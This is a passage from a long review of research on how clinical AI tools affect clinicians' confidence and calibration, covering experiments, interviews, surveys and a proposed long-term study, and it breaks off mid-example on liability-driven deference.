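Their figures support a narrower claim. Among people who began with average self-confidence, those with advice ended up no more confident than those without it. But the advice weakened the link between confidence before and after the task, with a slope of 0.68 compared with 0.79 without advice. It seems to have made people who began unsure more confident and people who began confident slightly less so. On the standardised scale, someone who started one standard deviation below average would end about 0.11 higher with advice than without it, and someone who started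 one above would end about 0.11 lower. This effect only just reached statistical significance, and it had disappeared by the last event, when both groups again planned alone.

Colombatto and colleagues also deleted important steps from the AI's advice to see whether people would put them back. In the first study they deleted one step per plan, and people included it in 30 per cent of the plans they wrote without advice and 15 per cent of those they wrote with it. In the second they deleted three, and people included 25 per cent of the missing steps without advice and 18 per cent with it. The advised plans were still more complete overall. People's average confidence in themselves did not reflect that they had overlooked more of the deleted steps when they had advice.

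Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave people reasoning questions in the style of the US law school admission test, with or without a language model, in two experiments with 246 and 452 participants. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review by an independent researcher, reports that access to the model raised scores by about three points in the first experiment, but that people overestimated their scores by about four points. The weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most when working without AI, but this pattern weakened or disappeared when people used it.

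Koch calls this "metacognitive decoupling". He argues that AI improves people's work much more than their understanding, and that people judge themselves by their work. Their self-assessment then rises with the quality of the work, even if they could not have done it alone. He expects the effect to be weaker in people who have other evidence of their ability, such as expertise or outside feedback, which would include many clinicians. This is a prediction, and Koch calls for tests in clinical reasoning.

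The people who answered the law school questions were also rating work they had done with AI. A physician could be too sure of a diagnosis she reached with ChatGPT and still doubt that she could have reached it alone.

### Drifting towards the AI's answers

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, which poorly represents working with an AI over a career. In *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence*, Lee, Cho and colleagues followed people over three sessions in each of six studies. Participants worked with an AI that outperformed them at rating companies' creditworthiness. This is the situation people worry about, but with credit ratings instead of diagnoses.

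As people gained experience, their first estimates moved closer to the AI's advice. There are at least three possible reasons: they may have learned from the AI how to rate companies better, guessed its advice and given that answer, or lost faith in their own methods. The journal's summary includes no ratings of self-confidence, so the finding cannot show that confidence fell.

People whose first estimates were further from the AI's revised them by more, but closed a smaller share of the gap. For example, a person two grades away might move one and a half grades, and a person six grades away might move three (the figures are invented). The size of this effect varied with people's experience of making such decisions. Apparently, even people using a superior AI do not simply adopt its rating when it differs greatly from their own. People also tended to stay further from the AI's rating when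 they had extra information about a company, unless that information pointed to a similar rating.

If clinicians' judgements converge on the AI's, their second opinions could become less valuable even if they lose no confidence, because a second opinion is valuable for its independence. If a radiologist's first impressions gradually come to match the AI's, including its mistakes, she will disagree with it less often while still feeling quite sure of herself.

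### Measuring oneself against the AI

People judge their ability partly by comparing themselves with others, and usually feel less able when the other person is somewhat similar to them but better. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence*, Reich and Teeny (2025) tested whether people now compare themselves with AI in this way. They recruited people online and showed them the same joke, drawing, poem or story, but told some that an AI had made it and others that a person had. None of this material was clinical.

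People who thought they were looking at an AI's work were more confident that they could do better. For a short story, their confidence averaged 5.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 among those who thought a person had written it. They were also more willing to write a story themselves (24 per cent, compared with 15 per cent). The extra confidence was not matched by better work in a further experiment, in which people wrote captions for a cartoon. Judges who did not know which group had written each caption found the two groups' captions equally funny.

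Reich and Teeny attribute the boost in confidence to a belief that AI is worse than people at creative work. The boost was smaller when the task was summarising facts, which people think AI does about as well as a person. Diagnosis is probably closer to summarising facts than to creative work, so doctors would probably get a smaller boost from comparing themselves with AI. This doesn't mean their confidence would fall. The experiments compared AI with another person, so they don't show whether people who think an AI is better than they are end up less confident than people who make no comparison.

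A direct test would be to tell people truthfully that an AI had outperformed them and then ask how good they thought they were. The feedback group in the income experiment came close to this. After each question in the middle stage, participants saw whether they had been right and whether the AI had, so over 40 questions they could see that the AI was right much more often. Their confidence still moved towards the AI's level, which for most of them meant upwards.

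However, the participants in that experiment were crowdworkers who spent about half an hour guessing strangers' incomes, and nobody's career or sense of self depended on being good at it. A radiologist has spent years becoming someone whose readings other doctors trust, so losing to an AI might hurt her confidence more. But she also has thousands of correct diagnoses to weigh against one bad comparison, which might protect her. The experiment did not include clinicians, so it does not show which effect is stronger.

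### When should a stronger AI lower confidence?

Albert Bandura, the psychologist who introduced the idea of self-efficacy in the 1970s, argued that people judge their abilities from four sources: their own successes and failures, comparison with others, what people tell them, and their bodily state. He considered people's own successes the most powerful source. His theory predicts that the same AI could raise clinicians' confidence in one department and lower it in another.

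A clinician who commits to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and then finds she was right, has a success of her own. If the AI's answer is already on the screen when she opens the case, she learns much less from a correct diagnosis, because she can't know whether she would have reached it unaided. She may take the credit anyway, as people appear to do, judging by the law school questions. Or she may credit the AI, and after some years have few recent successes she regards as her own. If the AI keeps marking things she has just overlooked, she accumulates failures that are hard to attribute to anyone else.

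Comparison with a stronger AI should hurt a radiologist's confidence most when she sees the AI as a kind of colleague. If she sees it as an instrument, losing to it may mean no more to her than losing to a calculator at long division. She may also care more about her standing among other radiologists, which does not change if the AI outperforms all of them. A trainee who does not yet know how she compares with her colleagues can take less reassurance from this.

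Persuasion can come from a head of department who announces that the AI outperforms the staff, from headlines about AI outperforming doctors in general, or from the AI itself. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, for example, GPT-4 repeated physicians' own diagnoses back to them.

A red alert during a consultation may make a clinician's heart race, and she may take this bodily reaction as a sign that she can't handle the case. An AI that cuts her workload might leave her calmer and more confident. None of the experiments above measured either effect.

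The balance of these influences probably depends on how soon clinicians find out whether they were right. A chess player can learn within minutes that a move was bad, but a radiologist who reads screening mammograms may wait two years for a missed cancer to appear, and hears nothing about most of her correct readings. She sees little of her own record, the best evidence of her ability, so she can be swayed more by comparison with the AI, other people's opinions and the confidence the AI displays. In the income experiment, the AI had a more lasting effect on people who received no feedback, which is consistent with this explanation. Li and colleagues suggest showing people their own accuracy as a remedy. If this reasoning is right, a stronger AI is most likely to cause unwarranted self-doubt where clinicians often hear that it is better than they are and seldom learn when they were right.

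## What happens to clinicians' measured confidence when they use AI?

In most studies where clinicians rate their confidence with and without AI, they are slightly more confident with it. The rise is usually less than half a point on a five- or six-point scale, and accuracy does not always rise too. In some studies, confidence hardly changes. Average confidence did not fall in any of the comparisons below when clinicians saw AI output.

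### Confidence with and without AI

In the largest of these studies, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students. Participants had 30 seconds to decide whether each ear was normal, was acutely infected or had fluid behind the eardrum without acute infection, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Immediately afterwards, they saw the same photographs in a new order, with diagnostic probabilities labelled as an AI's. The researchers had invented these probabilities so that the top diagnosis was right for 18 of the 21 photographs.

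In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten residents with 3 to 12 months' experience of breast imaging first assessed mammograms of 223 breasts without AI. At least four weeks later, they reassessed the mammograms while viewing the AI's findings and their own earlier answers. When their confidence changed, it rose more than six times as often as it fell.

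In both studies, confidence could have risen partly because participants were seeing the same images a second time. Two smaller studies addressed this by giving participants different cases with and without AI and varying which condition came first.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested AICare, a system that estimates patients' risk from their medical records. Sixteen clinicians in China, mostly doctors, judged how likely patients with kidney failure were to die within a year, or how likely pregnant women were to give birth prematurely. Each judged five cases with AICare and five without.

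In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), 16 specialists in heart rehabilitation and exercise adjusted exercise plans for six invented patients at risk of heart disease. For three patients, a language model summarised a year of data on activity, sleep and blood pressure. The specialists rated their confidence in the plan, which is a treatment decision rather than a diagnosis.

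| Study | Scale | Confidence without AI | Confidence with AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedman and colleagues (eardrums) | 1–6 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 64% to 75% |
| Radiology residents (mammograms) | 1–5 | 3.95 | 4.16 | Exact agreement with experts 46.6% to 47.6% (could be chance) |
| Zhu and colleagues (risk from records) | 1–5 | 3.29 | 3.71 | 62.5% to 72.5% in eight clinicians (could be chance) |
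| Pakianathan and colleagues (exercise plans) | 1–5 | 4.27 | 4.38 | Not measured |

### Is the extra confidence earned?

The doctors and students who judged eardrums had some reason to feel more confident with AI, because they were right more often when they used it. But without AI, women rated their confidence lower than men did (3.8 compared with 4.1) although the two groups were equally accurate, so the ratings did not depend only on skill.

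The mammography residents chose exactly the same category as the experts hardly more often than before. However, they identified 82 per cent of the breasts that the experts judged suspicious enough to consider a biopsy, up from 72 per cent. When they changed a category, they moved closer to the experts' answer 131 times and further away 80 times.

In 325 readings, the residents changed their confidence but not the category. They gave the reason as "trust in AI over initial judgment" in 271 of these. Some of those answers may reflect reassurance rather than self-doubt, because "trust in AI" was the closest option for a resident who felt reassured when the AI agreed with her. The only other options were that the AI had highlighted an overlooked finding and "other/unclear".

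With AICare, clinicians' confidence rose by more than chance would readily explain, but their accuracy did not. However, Zhu and colleagues compared accuracy in only eight of the 16 clinicians, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement. Those eight got 29 of 40 answers right with AICare and 25 of 40 without. The junior clinicians gained the most confidence, from 3.00 to 3.69, while the three of them whose accuracy was compared got 9 of 15 answers right with AICare and 11 of 15 without. That is a difference of only two answers, but a rise in confidence alongside a fall in accuracy would be alarming if it held up in a larger group.

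The AI's predictions may not have produced the extra confidence, either. AICare also gave the clinicians interactive charts of records they otherwise saw as a static summary, and the charts may have reassured them by making the records easier to check. One chief physician described using the system as "a process of verification and comparison".

Clinicians can become more confident even when the AI helping them performs worse than they do. *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues, 2026) asked six dental students, six dentists and six dental radiologists to look for early tooth decay on X-rays, first alone and then, at least four weeks later, with a commercial AI's markings. Confidence rose in all three groups, but only the students became significantly more accurate.

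The researchers also scored agreement with an expert panel on a scale where 1 is perfect. The dental radiologists scored 0.75 alone and 0.73 with AI. The AI scored 0.67, after an expert had converted its markings into stages of decay. The radiologists felt surer with AI but were no more accurate, and the AI was less accurate than they were alone. Their results give no sign that the AI offered useful confirmation, although a less accurate AI can do so.

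### Where confidence barely changed

The specialists who planned exercise had little room to become more confident, because their confidence already averaged 4.27 out of 5 without the summaries. The summaries also described the data without recommending a plan, so the specialists had no other plan to compare with their own. Those who trusted a summary more tended to be more confident in the resulting plan. Trust may have made them more confident, or some people may give high ratings to everything.

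In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, a junior and a senior reader looked for bulges in the brain's blood vessels. Neither reader's confidence differed significantly when they used AI, though a study of two readers can't show much about clinicians in general.

The 2023 study *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found that physicians' confidence was not strongly affected by whether advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a radiologist, or by whether the abnormality was marked on the image. All 222 physicians received correct advice, so the study had no unaided group for comparison. The markings changed average confidence by at most about 0.10 points on a seven-point scale, and the AI label made a clear difference only among radiologists. Radiologists were 0.72 points more confident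 than the other physicians, a much larger difference than the label or the markings made.

### When the AI disagrees

If AI lowers clinicians' confidence, it should do so mostly when it contradicts their answers. An average over all cases could hide this drop if the AI confirms their answers more often than it contradicts them.

In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (Micocci, Borsci and colleagues, 2021), 50 general practitioners (GPs), most with less than five years' experience, diagnosed ten skin lesions from pictures and patient details. The GPs then saw a fictitious AI's diagnosis and could revise both their answer and their confidence, which the researchers reported as a percentage.

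| Lesions | AI's diagnosis | Correct diagnoses before and after | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five everyday cases | Right | 73.6% to 86.8% | Up 12.7 points |
| Three hard-to-judge cases | Right | 37.5% to 54% | Up 1.5 points (could be chance) |
| Two cases with misleading advice | Wrong | 46% to 22% | Up 5.7 points (could be chance) |

The GPs' confidence rose sharply on everyday cases, where the AI contradicted about a quarter of their first answers, but hardly moved on hard-to-judge cases, where it contradicted more than 60 per cent. This fits the idea that doctors become more confident when AI confirms their answers, and that contradiction limits this gain. However, the lesions in the second set were also harder to judge, which could itself have kept confidence down.

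The bottom row is best read as showing that doctors' confidence stayed about the same while bad advice from the AI cut correct diagnoses by half. Confidence seems to rise in that row, but Micocci and colleagues found in a statistical test that the AI did not affect confidence in these cases.

Hedman and colleagues found the same thing with the three eardrum pictures that their AI got wrong. Accuracy on these fell from 41 to 25 per cent, while average confidence stayed at 3.2. Participants had been less sure of these pictures from the start, so they had some sense that the pictures were difficult, but not that the AI was making their answers worse. In both studies, wrong advice worsened calibration without lowering confidence.

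A flat average could still hide increases and decreases in confidence that cancel out. Among the answers on those three eardrums, 322 were right before the AI's wrong advice appeared, and participants changed 174 of them to wrong ones. Another 455 were already wrong, and some of these must have matched the AI's mistake. Doctors' confidence may rise when the AI repeats their mistake and fall when it contradicts their correct answer. Splitting the results by whether the AI was right puts both cases in the same group, so researchers would have to split them by whether the AI agreed with the doctor's first answer.

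In the eardrum study, participants' average confidence rose even though the AI contradicted their first answers in at least a third of all cases. This is not strong evidence that contradiction does little harm, because many participants may not have noticed that the AI disagreed with them. They saw the pictures again in a different order, without their earlier answers.

The mammography residents, who could see their earlier answers, lowered their confidence in only 57 of 2,230 readings. With the AI, they were most likely to revise an answer when they had been unsure at first. They changed their category, their confidence or both in 77 per cent of the readings they had given the lowest confidence rating, compared with 5 per cent of those they had given the highest.

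### Why a rise does not rule out erosion

Clinicians who can see the AI's output when they rate their confidence are rating a joint decision. The radiologist from the invented hospital, for example, is right on 88 per cent of scans by herself and works with an AI that is right on 92 per cent. If she follows the AI whenever they disagree, 92 per cent of her final answers will be right, so her average confidence should rise from 88 to 92 per cent. This rise does not show whether she has begun to doubt herself.

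Now suppose that after a year she believes she is right on only 75 per cent of the scans she reads alone, although her accuracy on them is still 88 per cent. She remains 92 per cent sure of her answers with AI. A researcher who tested her then would report that AI raised her confidence by 17 points, compared with 4 points a year earlier, so her loss of confidence in herself would look like a bigger benefit from AI.

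Nobody had used the fictitious AIs in the eardrum and skin studies before, so earlier use can't have eroded those participants' confidence. Zhu and colleagues, however, describe AICare as already part of daily work at the participating hospitals. Earlier use could have affected some of those clinicians' unaided ratings, but nobody can tell without ratings from before AICare arrived.

The AICare study could allow a very small test of whether clinicians' confidence drops when they lose access to the tool. Nine of the clinicians judged their unaided cases after using AICare, and seven judged them before. If the nine were less confident without AI than the seven, that would suggest it does. But with so few people and a single session of about an hour, even a clear difference would be weak evidence about the effect of using AI for months.

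This lack of long-term evidence is common. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covered 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025 and found that most used short-term measures of task performance. Of the 57 that measured trust in the AI, only six checked whether that trust matched the AI's performance. Researchers had not systematically tracked deskilling over time, and the review calls for longer studies in working clinics. It did not search specifically for studies of lost confidence, so it can't show that none exist.

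Among the better-designed experiments, the one by Schlicker and colleagues had no group working without AI. Those by Li and colleagues and by Colombatto and colleagues did not test clinicians or follow participants beyond one sitting.

### The missing study

A proper test of erosion needs repeated ratings on cases without AI, and a control group. Suppose 40 radiology departments are about to buy the same AI. Researchers could randomly choose 20 to receive it now and have the rest wait a year. They would then proceed as follows:

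1. Before the AI arrives, radiologists in all 40 departments read a set of old scans without AI. The researchers already know the right answers from biopsies or follow-up. For each scan, the radiologists give a diagnosis and the percentage chance that they are right. They also fill in a questionnaire about their general ability to diagnose.
2. The first 20 departments start using the AI in their daily work.
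3. After three, six and twelve months, radiologists in both groups read new sets of equally difficult scans without AI and answer the same questions. They know beforehand that no AI output will appear.
4. The researchers keep everyone's test scores back until the end, because knowing them could improve the radiologists' calibration.

Using old scans means no patient goes without AI for the sake of the test. If clinicians give their confidence as a percentage, researchers can compare it directly with accuracy, which they can't do with the scales in the studies above.

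In an invented example, average confidence starts at 90 per cent in two groups, then falls to 82 per cent in the group using AI and 88 per cent in the group without it. The AI would account for about six points of the fall. If both groups were right on 88 per cent of scans throughout, the AI group would have gone from slightly overconfident to clearly underconfident, and its loss of confidence would be unwarranted. If the AI group's accuracy had also fallen to 82 per cent, its members' average confidence would match their accuracy.

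The researchers could also learn whether being contradicted by the AI causes the loss of confidence. Radiologists would record an answer and a confidence rating for a sample of everyday scans before seeing the AI's output. The researchers could then check whether confidence fell most among those the AI contradicted most often, and how often the AI was right. Only some of the departments should do this, because committing to an answer first might itself protect confidence.

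Such a study would need about 63 radiologists in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point effect on confidence. This assumes that the change in confidence over a year varies between radiologists with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, which is a guess. Researchers would need somewhat more radiologists if they assigned whole departments, because colleagues tend to resemble one another. The US Veterans Affairs study of colonoscopy already had a suitable design, because it randomised which facilities received the AI devices. In a similar roll-out, researchers could test endoscopists' confidence on recorded video before and after the devices arrived.

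Even this design would not detect a loss of confidence caused by headlines about AI outperforming doctors. Radiologists in the waiting departments read those headlines too, so confidence could fall in both groups, and the comparison would not show that AI had anything to do with it.

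## What do clinicians say about their confidence, and what pressures act on it at work?

Clinicians who have worked with an AI for months or years can describe how it has affected their confidence, even if nobody tested them before they started using it. They may not mention a loss of confidence that was too gradual to notice or too embarrassing to admit. Most of those interviewed say they find the AI reassuring. Some also describe pressures, such as the fear of being sued, that could make clinicians follow the AI however confident they are in their own judgement.

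### Two years with a stroke AI

In autumn 2017, two researchers spent two days in the radiology department of a German university hospital, where they watched radiologists at work and interviewed 14 of them, from assistant physicians to chief physicians. The hospital had been using an AI to help diagnose strokes for almost two years. The AI gave each brain scan a score from 0 to 10, where 10 meant no visible damage, and coloured in the areas it classified as damaged. Clinical studies had found it about as good as stroke experts. It rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed about half of what it should have found.

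Most of the radiologists looked at the scan before they saw the AI's result, which came too late for the urgent decision about whether the patient was having a stroke. They used the AI mainly for the detailed report that followed. By then they had formed their own opinion, which the AI's result could confirm or contradict.

The researchers classed each radiologist's diagnostic self-efficacy as low, medium or high, and found three patterns of use.

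| Pattern | Self-efficacy | When the AI agreed | When the AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensifying (using the AI more and more) | Low to medium | Felt surer of the diagnosis | Looked for mistakes in their own reasoning and in the AI's result |
| Deflecting (recommending it to less experienced colleagues) | Medium to high | Took this as a sign that the AI was accurate | Quickly dismissed the AI's result |
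| Abandoning (wanting the hospital to remove it) | Mostly high | Paid little or no attention | Dwelt on the AI's errors |

Three physicians differed on the usefulness of the same AI. An assistant physician who used it heavily valued having a second opinion at four in the morning after an hour's sleep. A chief physician refused to let it influence any decision but thought it would nudge a first-year doctor in the right direction. Another assistant physician, with seven years in radiology, saw no need for feedback from software that was "rarely right".

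From the interviews, the researchers derived six propositions:

1. Radiologists with lower self-efficacy are more likely to use the AI to resolve uncertainty, which the researchers call "sensedemanding".
2. Over time, this leads them to use the AI more and raises their self-efficacy.
3. Radiologists with higher self-efficacy are more likely to try to shape how colleagues see the AI ("sensegiving").
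4. Over time, these radiologists gain no self-efficacy from the AI and leave it to less experienced colleagues.
5. Radiologists with high self-efficacy are more likely than others to reject the idea that they need an AI's support ("sensebreaking").
6. Over time, these radiologists gain no self-efficacy from the AI and stop using it.

None of the six predicts that self-efficacy will fall, and the second describes how it could rise. Each time the AI's finding matches a radiologist's, she becomes surer of that diagnosis, and after many such cases she becomes more confident in her ability overall. If the findings differ, she learns either what she overlooked or where the AI is weak. The heavy users knew, for example, that it sometimes classified old stroke damage as new.

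The propositions about change over time are the least certain, because the researchers interviewed everyone only once. The heaviest users tended to have the lowest self-efficacy. Inexperience is a more likely explanation than heavy use, and one heavy user spoke of being "a young assistant physician only". But the interviews can't rule out that heavy use lowered self-efficacy.

That physician's answers to the survey questions came to 7 out of 10, but the researchers changed the classification to low after considering the rest of the interview. What people said about the AI may have influenced such judgements. The researchers also acknowledge that radiologists may have been more willing to report cases where the AI agreed with them than cases where it changed their minds. This AI was no better than an expert, so the interviews provide little evidence about working with an AI that is better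 than one.

### Doubt in the reading room

In *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence*, Lebovitz (2019) recorded radiologists' doubts as they arose, whereas interviews depend on what people remember and choose to tell. She spent three or four days a week in the radiology department of a large US hospital, where she observed 34 radiologists and more than 500 diagnostic decisions, about a third of which involved AI.

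Doubt was already part of radiologists' work. They questioned their first impressions aloud, went back to old scans and asked colleagues to take a look. These habits helped them avoid settling on a diagnosis too soon.

The AI added the most doubt to bone age estimation, a previously routine task of judging how mature a child's skeleton is. A radiologist compared an X-ray of the child's hand with standard images in a textbook and chose a tentative age. She then saw the AI's estimate, which the software had already entered in her report. The two estimates agreed only about a third of the time.

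When radiologists disagreed with the AI, they asked who had trained it and whether it gave weight to the same bones as they did. They also questioned themselves. One, whom Lebovitz calls Nadia, often disagreed with the AI and said, "maybe it's just me and I don't know how to read bone ages".

Nadia's remark is the plainest expression of self-doubt in these studies, and it is about her general ability rather than one X-ray. Even so, in one case she estimated a child's bone age at between 8 and 9, saw that the AI's estimate was closer to 10, checked the textbook again and kept her own answer.

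The paediatric radiologists disagreed with the AI's figure in about two-thirds of cases and corrected it in more than 68 per cent, so they seem to have changed it nearly every time they disagreed. They didn't necessarily go back to their first answer, since Nadia said she sometimes moved closer to the AI's. Lebovitz couldn't establish whether the radiologists or the AI were more accurate, so it is unclear whether Nadia's doubt was warranted.

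Radiologists who read chest scans and mammograms doubted themselves much less. They had used detection software for years and had dismissed many of its marks as false alarms. They usually switched it on only after reading the images, glanced at each mark and rarely changed their diagnosis. Trainees took the marks more seriously, and some said checking gave them peace of mind.

The bone-age AI also changed how some radiologists worked without making them noticeably less sure of themselves. They had normally reported whole years, or a range such as "between 12 and 13 years", but the AI gave years and months. One radiologist started doing the same, without deferring to the AI on any particular X-ray. She told Lebovitz that she had been giving months in her own estimates since the AI started.

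### Reassurance and second thoughts

More recent interviews also contain far more reassurance than self-doubt. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They were 17 dermatologists, six general practitioners and seven melanographers, who photograph and screen patients' skin. Most worked in Australia or New Zealand, and 25 had some experience with AI.

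Many clinicians preferred to make their own decision first and then see whether the AI's assessment supported it. One melanographer called the AI "a reassuring little friend in clinic". A dermatologist who had used AI said that the only thing it changed was confidence.

Another dermatologist, who compared the AI to a less expert colleague, reported having "used the AI and then second guessed myself", but thought that this was the purpose of a second opinion. Second thoughts about one mole are a change in diagnostic confidence, and clinicians also have them after talking to human colleagues. They become a problem if the clinician starts to expect to be wrong.

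One melanographer relied on the AI most when she was new and less as she saw more skin and learned more diagnoses, though she still used it. But another wondered whether she would lose her clinical skills, and said this kept her cautious. Partridge and colleagues recruited most of their participants through their own professional contacts and those contacts' recommendations, so they may have missed clinicians who were unhappy with AI or had little involvement with it.

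In *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, Alanazi, Tawfik and colleagues (2026) asked 14 intensive care nurses in Egypt how an AI-related tool had shaped their confidence or independence in a specific situation. Most described the tool as a support because it confirmed their assessments or drew their attention to something. One said, "It helps, not decides".

However, some of the nurses' examples were barcode scanners and infusion pumps with built-in safety limits, which don't necessarily use AI. A nurse may well feel safer when a pump stops a wrong dose, but the pump doesn't produce an assessment of her patient that could conflict with her own. Alanazi and colleagues also relied on the nurses' own reports, so they can't show that anyone's confidence rose.

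In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and interviewed 11. The study used mock alerts and invented cases. Only 22 of those surveyed had used AI in their clinical work. One physician summed up the general attitude as "trust, but verify". A nurse said she trusted AI "50%" and still went through the reasoning herself.

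Three-quarters of the clinicians trusted AI for stable patients, but only 44 per cent trusted it for critically ill ones. If they act on these answers, they will rely most on their own judgement for the patients at greatest risk, but the answers don't show how good they think that judgement is.

One intensive care physician in the Emory interviews said that their own examination skills fell short of their predecessors' and that younger doctors' skills had eroded further. The physician raised this as a warning about relying too much on technology, though the decline they described probably began before AI was used on the wards.

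### Fear of losing skills

Surveys cover many more clinicians, but most of their questions are about skills. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026, although not all of them answered every question. Two of its figures need careful interpretation.

The survey's figure of 81 per cent for physicians' AI use combines the 72 per cent who named at least one use in their practice with the 9 per cent who didn't know which AI tools their practice offered. Its chart labels the figure "awareness or use". The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39 per cent. Only 17 per cent used AI to assist with diagnosis, the use most likely to contradict a doctor's own opinion.

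In the survey, 88 per cent of physicians were at least mildly concerned that AI tools would erode skills. They answered separately for themselves, their colleagues, and current students and residents. Since 21 per cent were "not at all concerned" about themselves, the 88 per cent must include some who were worried only about others.

| Whose skills? | Rated their concern 4 or 5 out of 5 |
|---|---|
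| Current medical students and residents | 70% |
| Their colleagues | 40% |
| Their own | 28% |

Physicians with less than ten years in practice were more likely to be worried about their own skills than those with more than thirty (35 per cent compared with 21 per cent).

A survey of US healthcare workers published in June 2026 seems to show much more personal worry. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses in the survey feared losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. The article doesn't give the wording of the question or the number of respondents. The gap between 77 and 28 per cent may therefore come from differences in how the two surveys worded the question or in which answers they counted as worried.

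Neither figure measures lost confidence. A physician who fears that AI will take away her skills presumably believes that she has them now. She may worry because she is very sure of her own judgement and thinks it is worth keeping. The fear may also protect her skills if it leads her to practise without AI. But a physician who has stopped trusting her own readings may no longer see skill loss as much of a threat.

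The word "confidence" in a survey can also mislead. Darla and colleagues report that 77 per cent of the clinicians who had used AI were confident or moderately confident in its recommendations, which is different from confidence in their own judgement. Neither their survey nor the American Medical Association's report includes a question about whether clinicians trust themselves less than before. A suitable question would be, "Compared with before you used AI, how sure are you of the diagnoses you make without it?" Even then, clinicians may misremember how sure they used to be.

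### Lawsuits, colleagues and patients

Whether a clinician overrides an AI depends partly on her confidence, but also on the consequences she would face if she were wrong.

One chest radiologist told Lebovitz that the lawyer for a patient's family had kept asking why his report didn't mention a heart condition that the scan was not designed to diagnose. Although he believed he had read the scan correctly, years later he still added a carefully worded sentence to every report. He doubted that it would protect him from another lawsuit, but it made him feel better.

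An AI could make a malpractice case harder to defend. A radiologist who misses a tumour can argue that it was hard to see, but if an AI marked it and she dismissed the mark, the patient's lawyer can point out that she had a warning. Mock-jury experiments can test whether jurors are harsher when the AI marked the tumour, by presenting the same missed tumour and changing only what the AI found. But a clinician's behaviour depends on what she expects a jury to do, so she may defer to the AI out of fear even if real juries would be lenient.

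The American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI and make them more likely to adopt it. Clear rules on liability came top, with 31 per cent ranking them first. This shows that liability matters to physicians, but not whether it makes them follow AI or avoid it.

Clinicians can fear being judged by colleagues as much as being sued. At the US hospital, every signed report stayed in the archive, and radiologists who opened a patient's old scans sometimes found signs of disease that a colleague had missed, and would tell the colleague. One breast radiologist said that with 20 years of stored mammograms, someone could always go back and find a miss. If the hospital also stored the AI's marks, that person could see that the radiologist had overruled a correct warning.

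Reputation may also push experienced clinicians towards overriding the AI. The German chief physician and several of the Australasian experts regarded AI as more useful to people with less training. On that view, a senior doctor who admits that an AI changed her diagnosis is admitting that she needed a beginner's aid. Concern for status may partly explain why some clinicians say AI has no influence on them. A junior doctor has no such status to protect and may find it safer to agree with the AI.

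Patients also watch clinicians work, at least when they can see that AI is involved. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people recruited online to imagine having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg. They watched a video in which a technician checked the scan against a reference book, asked an AI to check it, or worked while an AI monitored the scan automatically. In some versions the technician made and corrected two mistakes, but the final scan was always satisfactory.

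People rated the technician's expertise highest, at 5.7 on average, when the AI monitored the scan automatically. The technician who asked the AI for help scored 5.0 and the one who used a book scored 4.6, though the difference between these two could be due to chance. Patients may therefore not think less of a professional whose work an AI checks. But the technician without AI had to look things up in a book in front of the patient, and that alone may have made a bad impression.

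Kim and colleagues combined their results with those of an earlier experiment on academic advisers and found that people thought less of a professional who had made mistakes, even when someone caught the mistakes and the work turned out well. People's trust in the AI did not clearly change. A clinician might reasonably conclude that if an AI corrects her in front of a patient, the patient will think less of her.

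The experiment doesn't show how patients judge a clinician who overrides an AI, because the AI was always right and the technician always followed its corrections. It also doesn't show how doctors judge one another, because the participants played patients.

### Time pressure

Time pressure can push a clinician towards the AI's answer or away from it, depending on which takes less work. Some of the German radiologists ignored AI results that differed from their own during the urgent first decision, because they thought the AI was probably wrong and didn't want to delay treatment. In the US hospital, a senior breast radiologist sometimes left the detection software off when in a rush.

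Another German radiologist saved time when the AI agreed with their own reading. If they saw nothing critical and the AI gave a score of 10, they looked only quickly through the rest of the images. A radiologist who does this isn't deferring to the AI, because there is no disagreement to resolve, and may feel very confident. But the quick look makes them less likely to find damage that both they and the AI missed at first, and this AI missed a lot.

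The bone-age AI's figure was already in the report, so accepting it took no effort, while a radiologist who disagreed had to go back to the textbook and correct the figure. Nadia said the AI slowed her down because she didn't trust it. The radiologists in that department made the effort anyway. Radiologists with a longer queue might leave the figure unchanged without losing confidence in their own ability.

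### How a confident clinician comes to defer

Suppose the radiologist from the invented hospital is 95 per cent sure that a shadow on a lung scan is a scar, even after taking the AI's mark into account. She can report a scar or order a follow-up scan. An unnecessary follow-up causes her 3 points of trouble, in extra work and complaints. Reporting a scar when the shadow is cancer causes her 40 points, or 100 if the record shows that the AI marked the shadow (all these figures are invented).

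She can compare the expected cost to herself of each choice:

| | Reporting a scar | Ordering a follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will see the AI's mark | 5% × 40 = 2.0 | 95% × 3 = 2.85 |
| The AI's mark is on the record | 5% × 100 = 5.0 | 95% × 3 = 2.85 |

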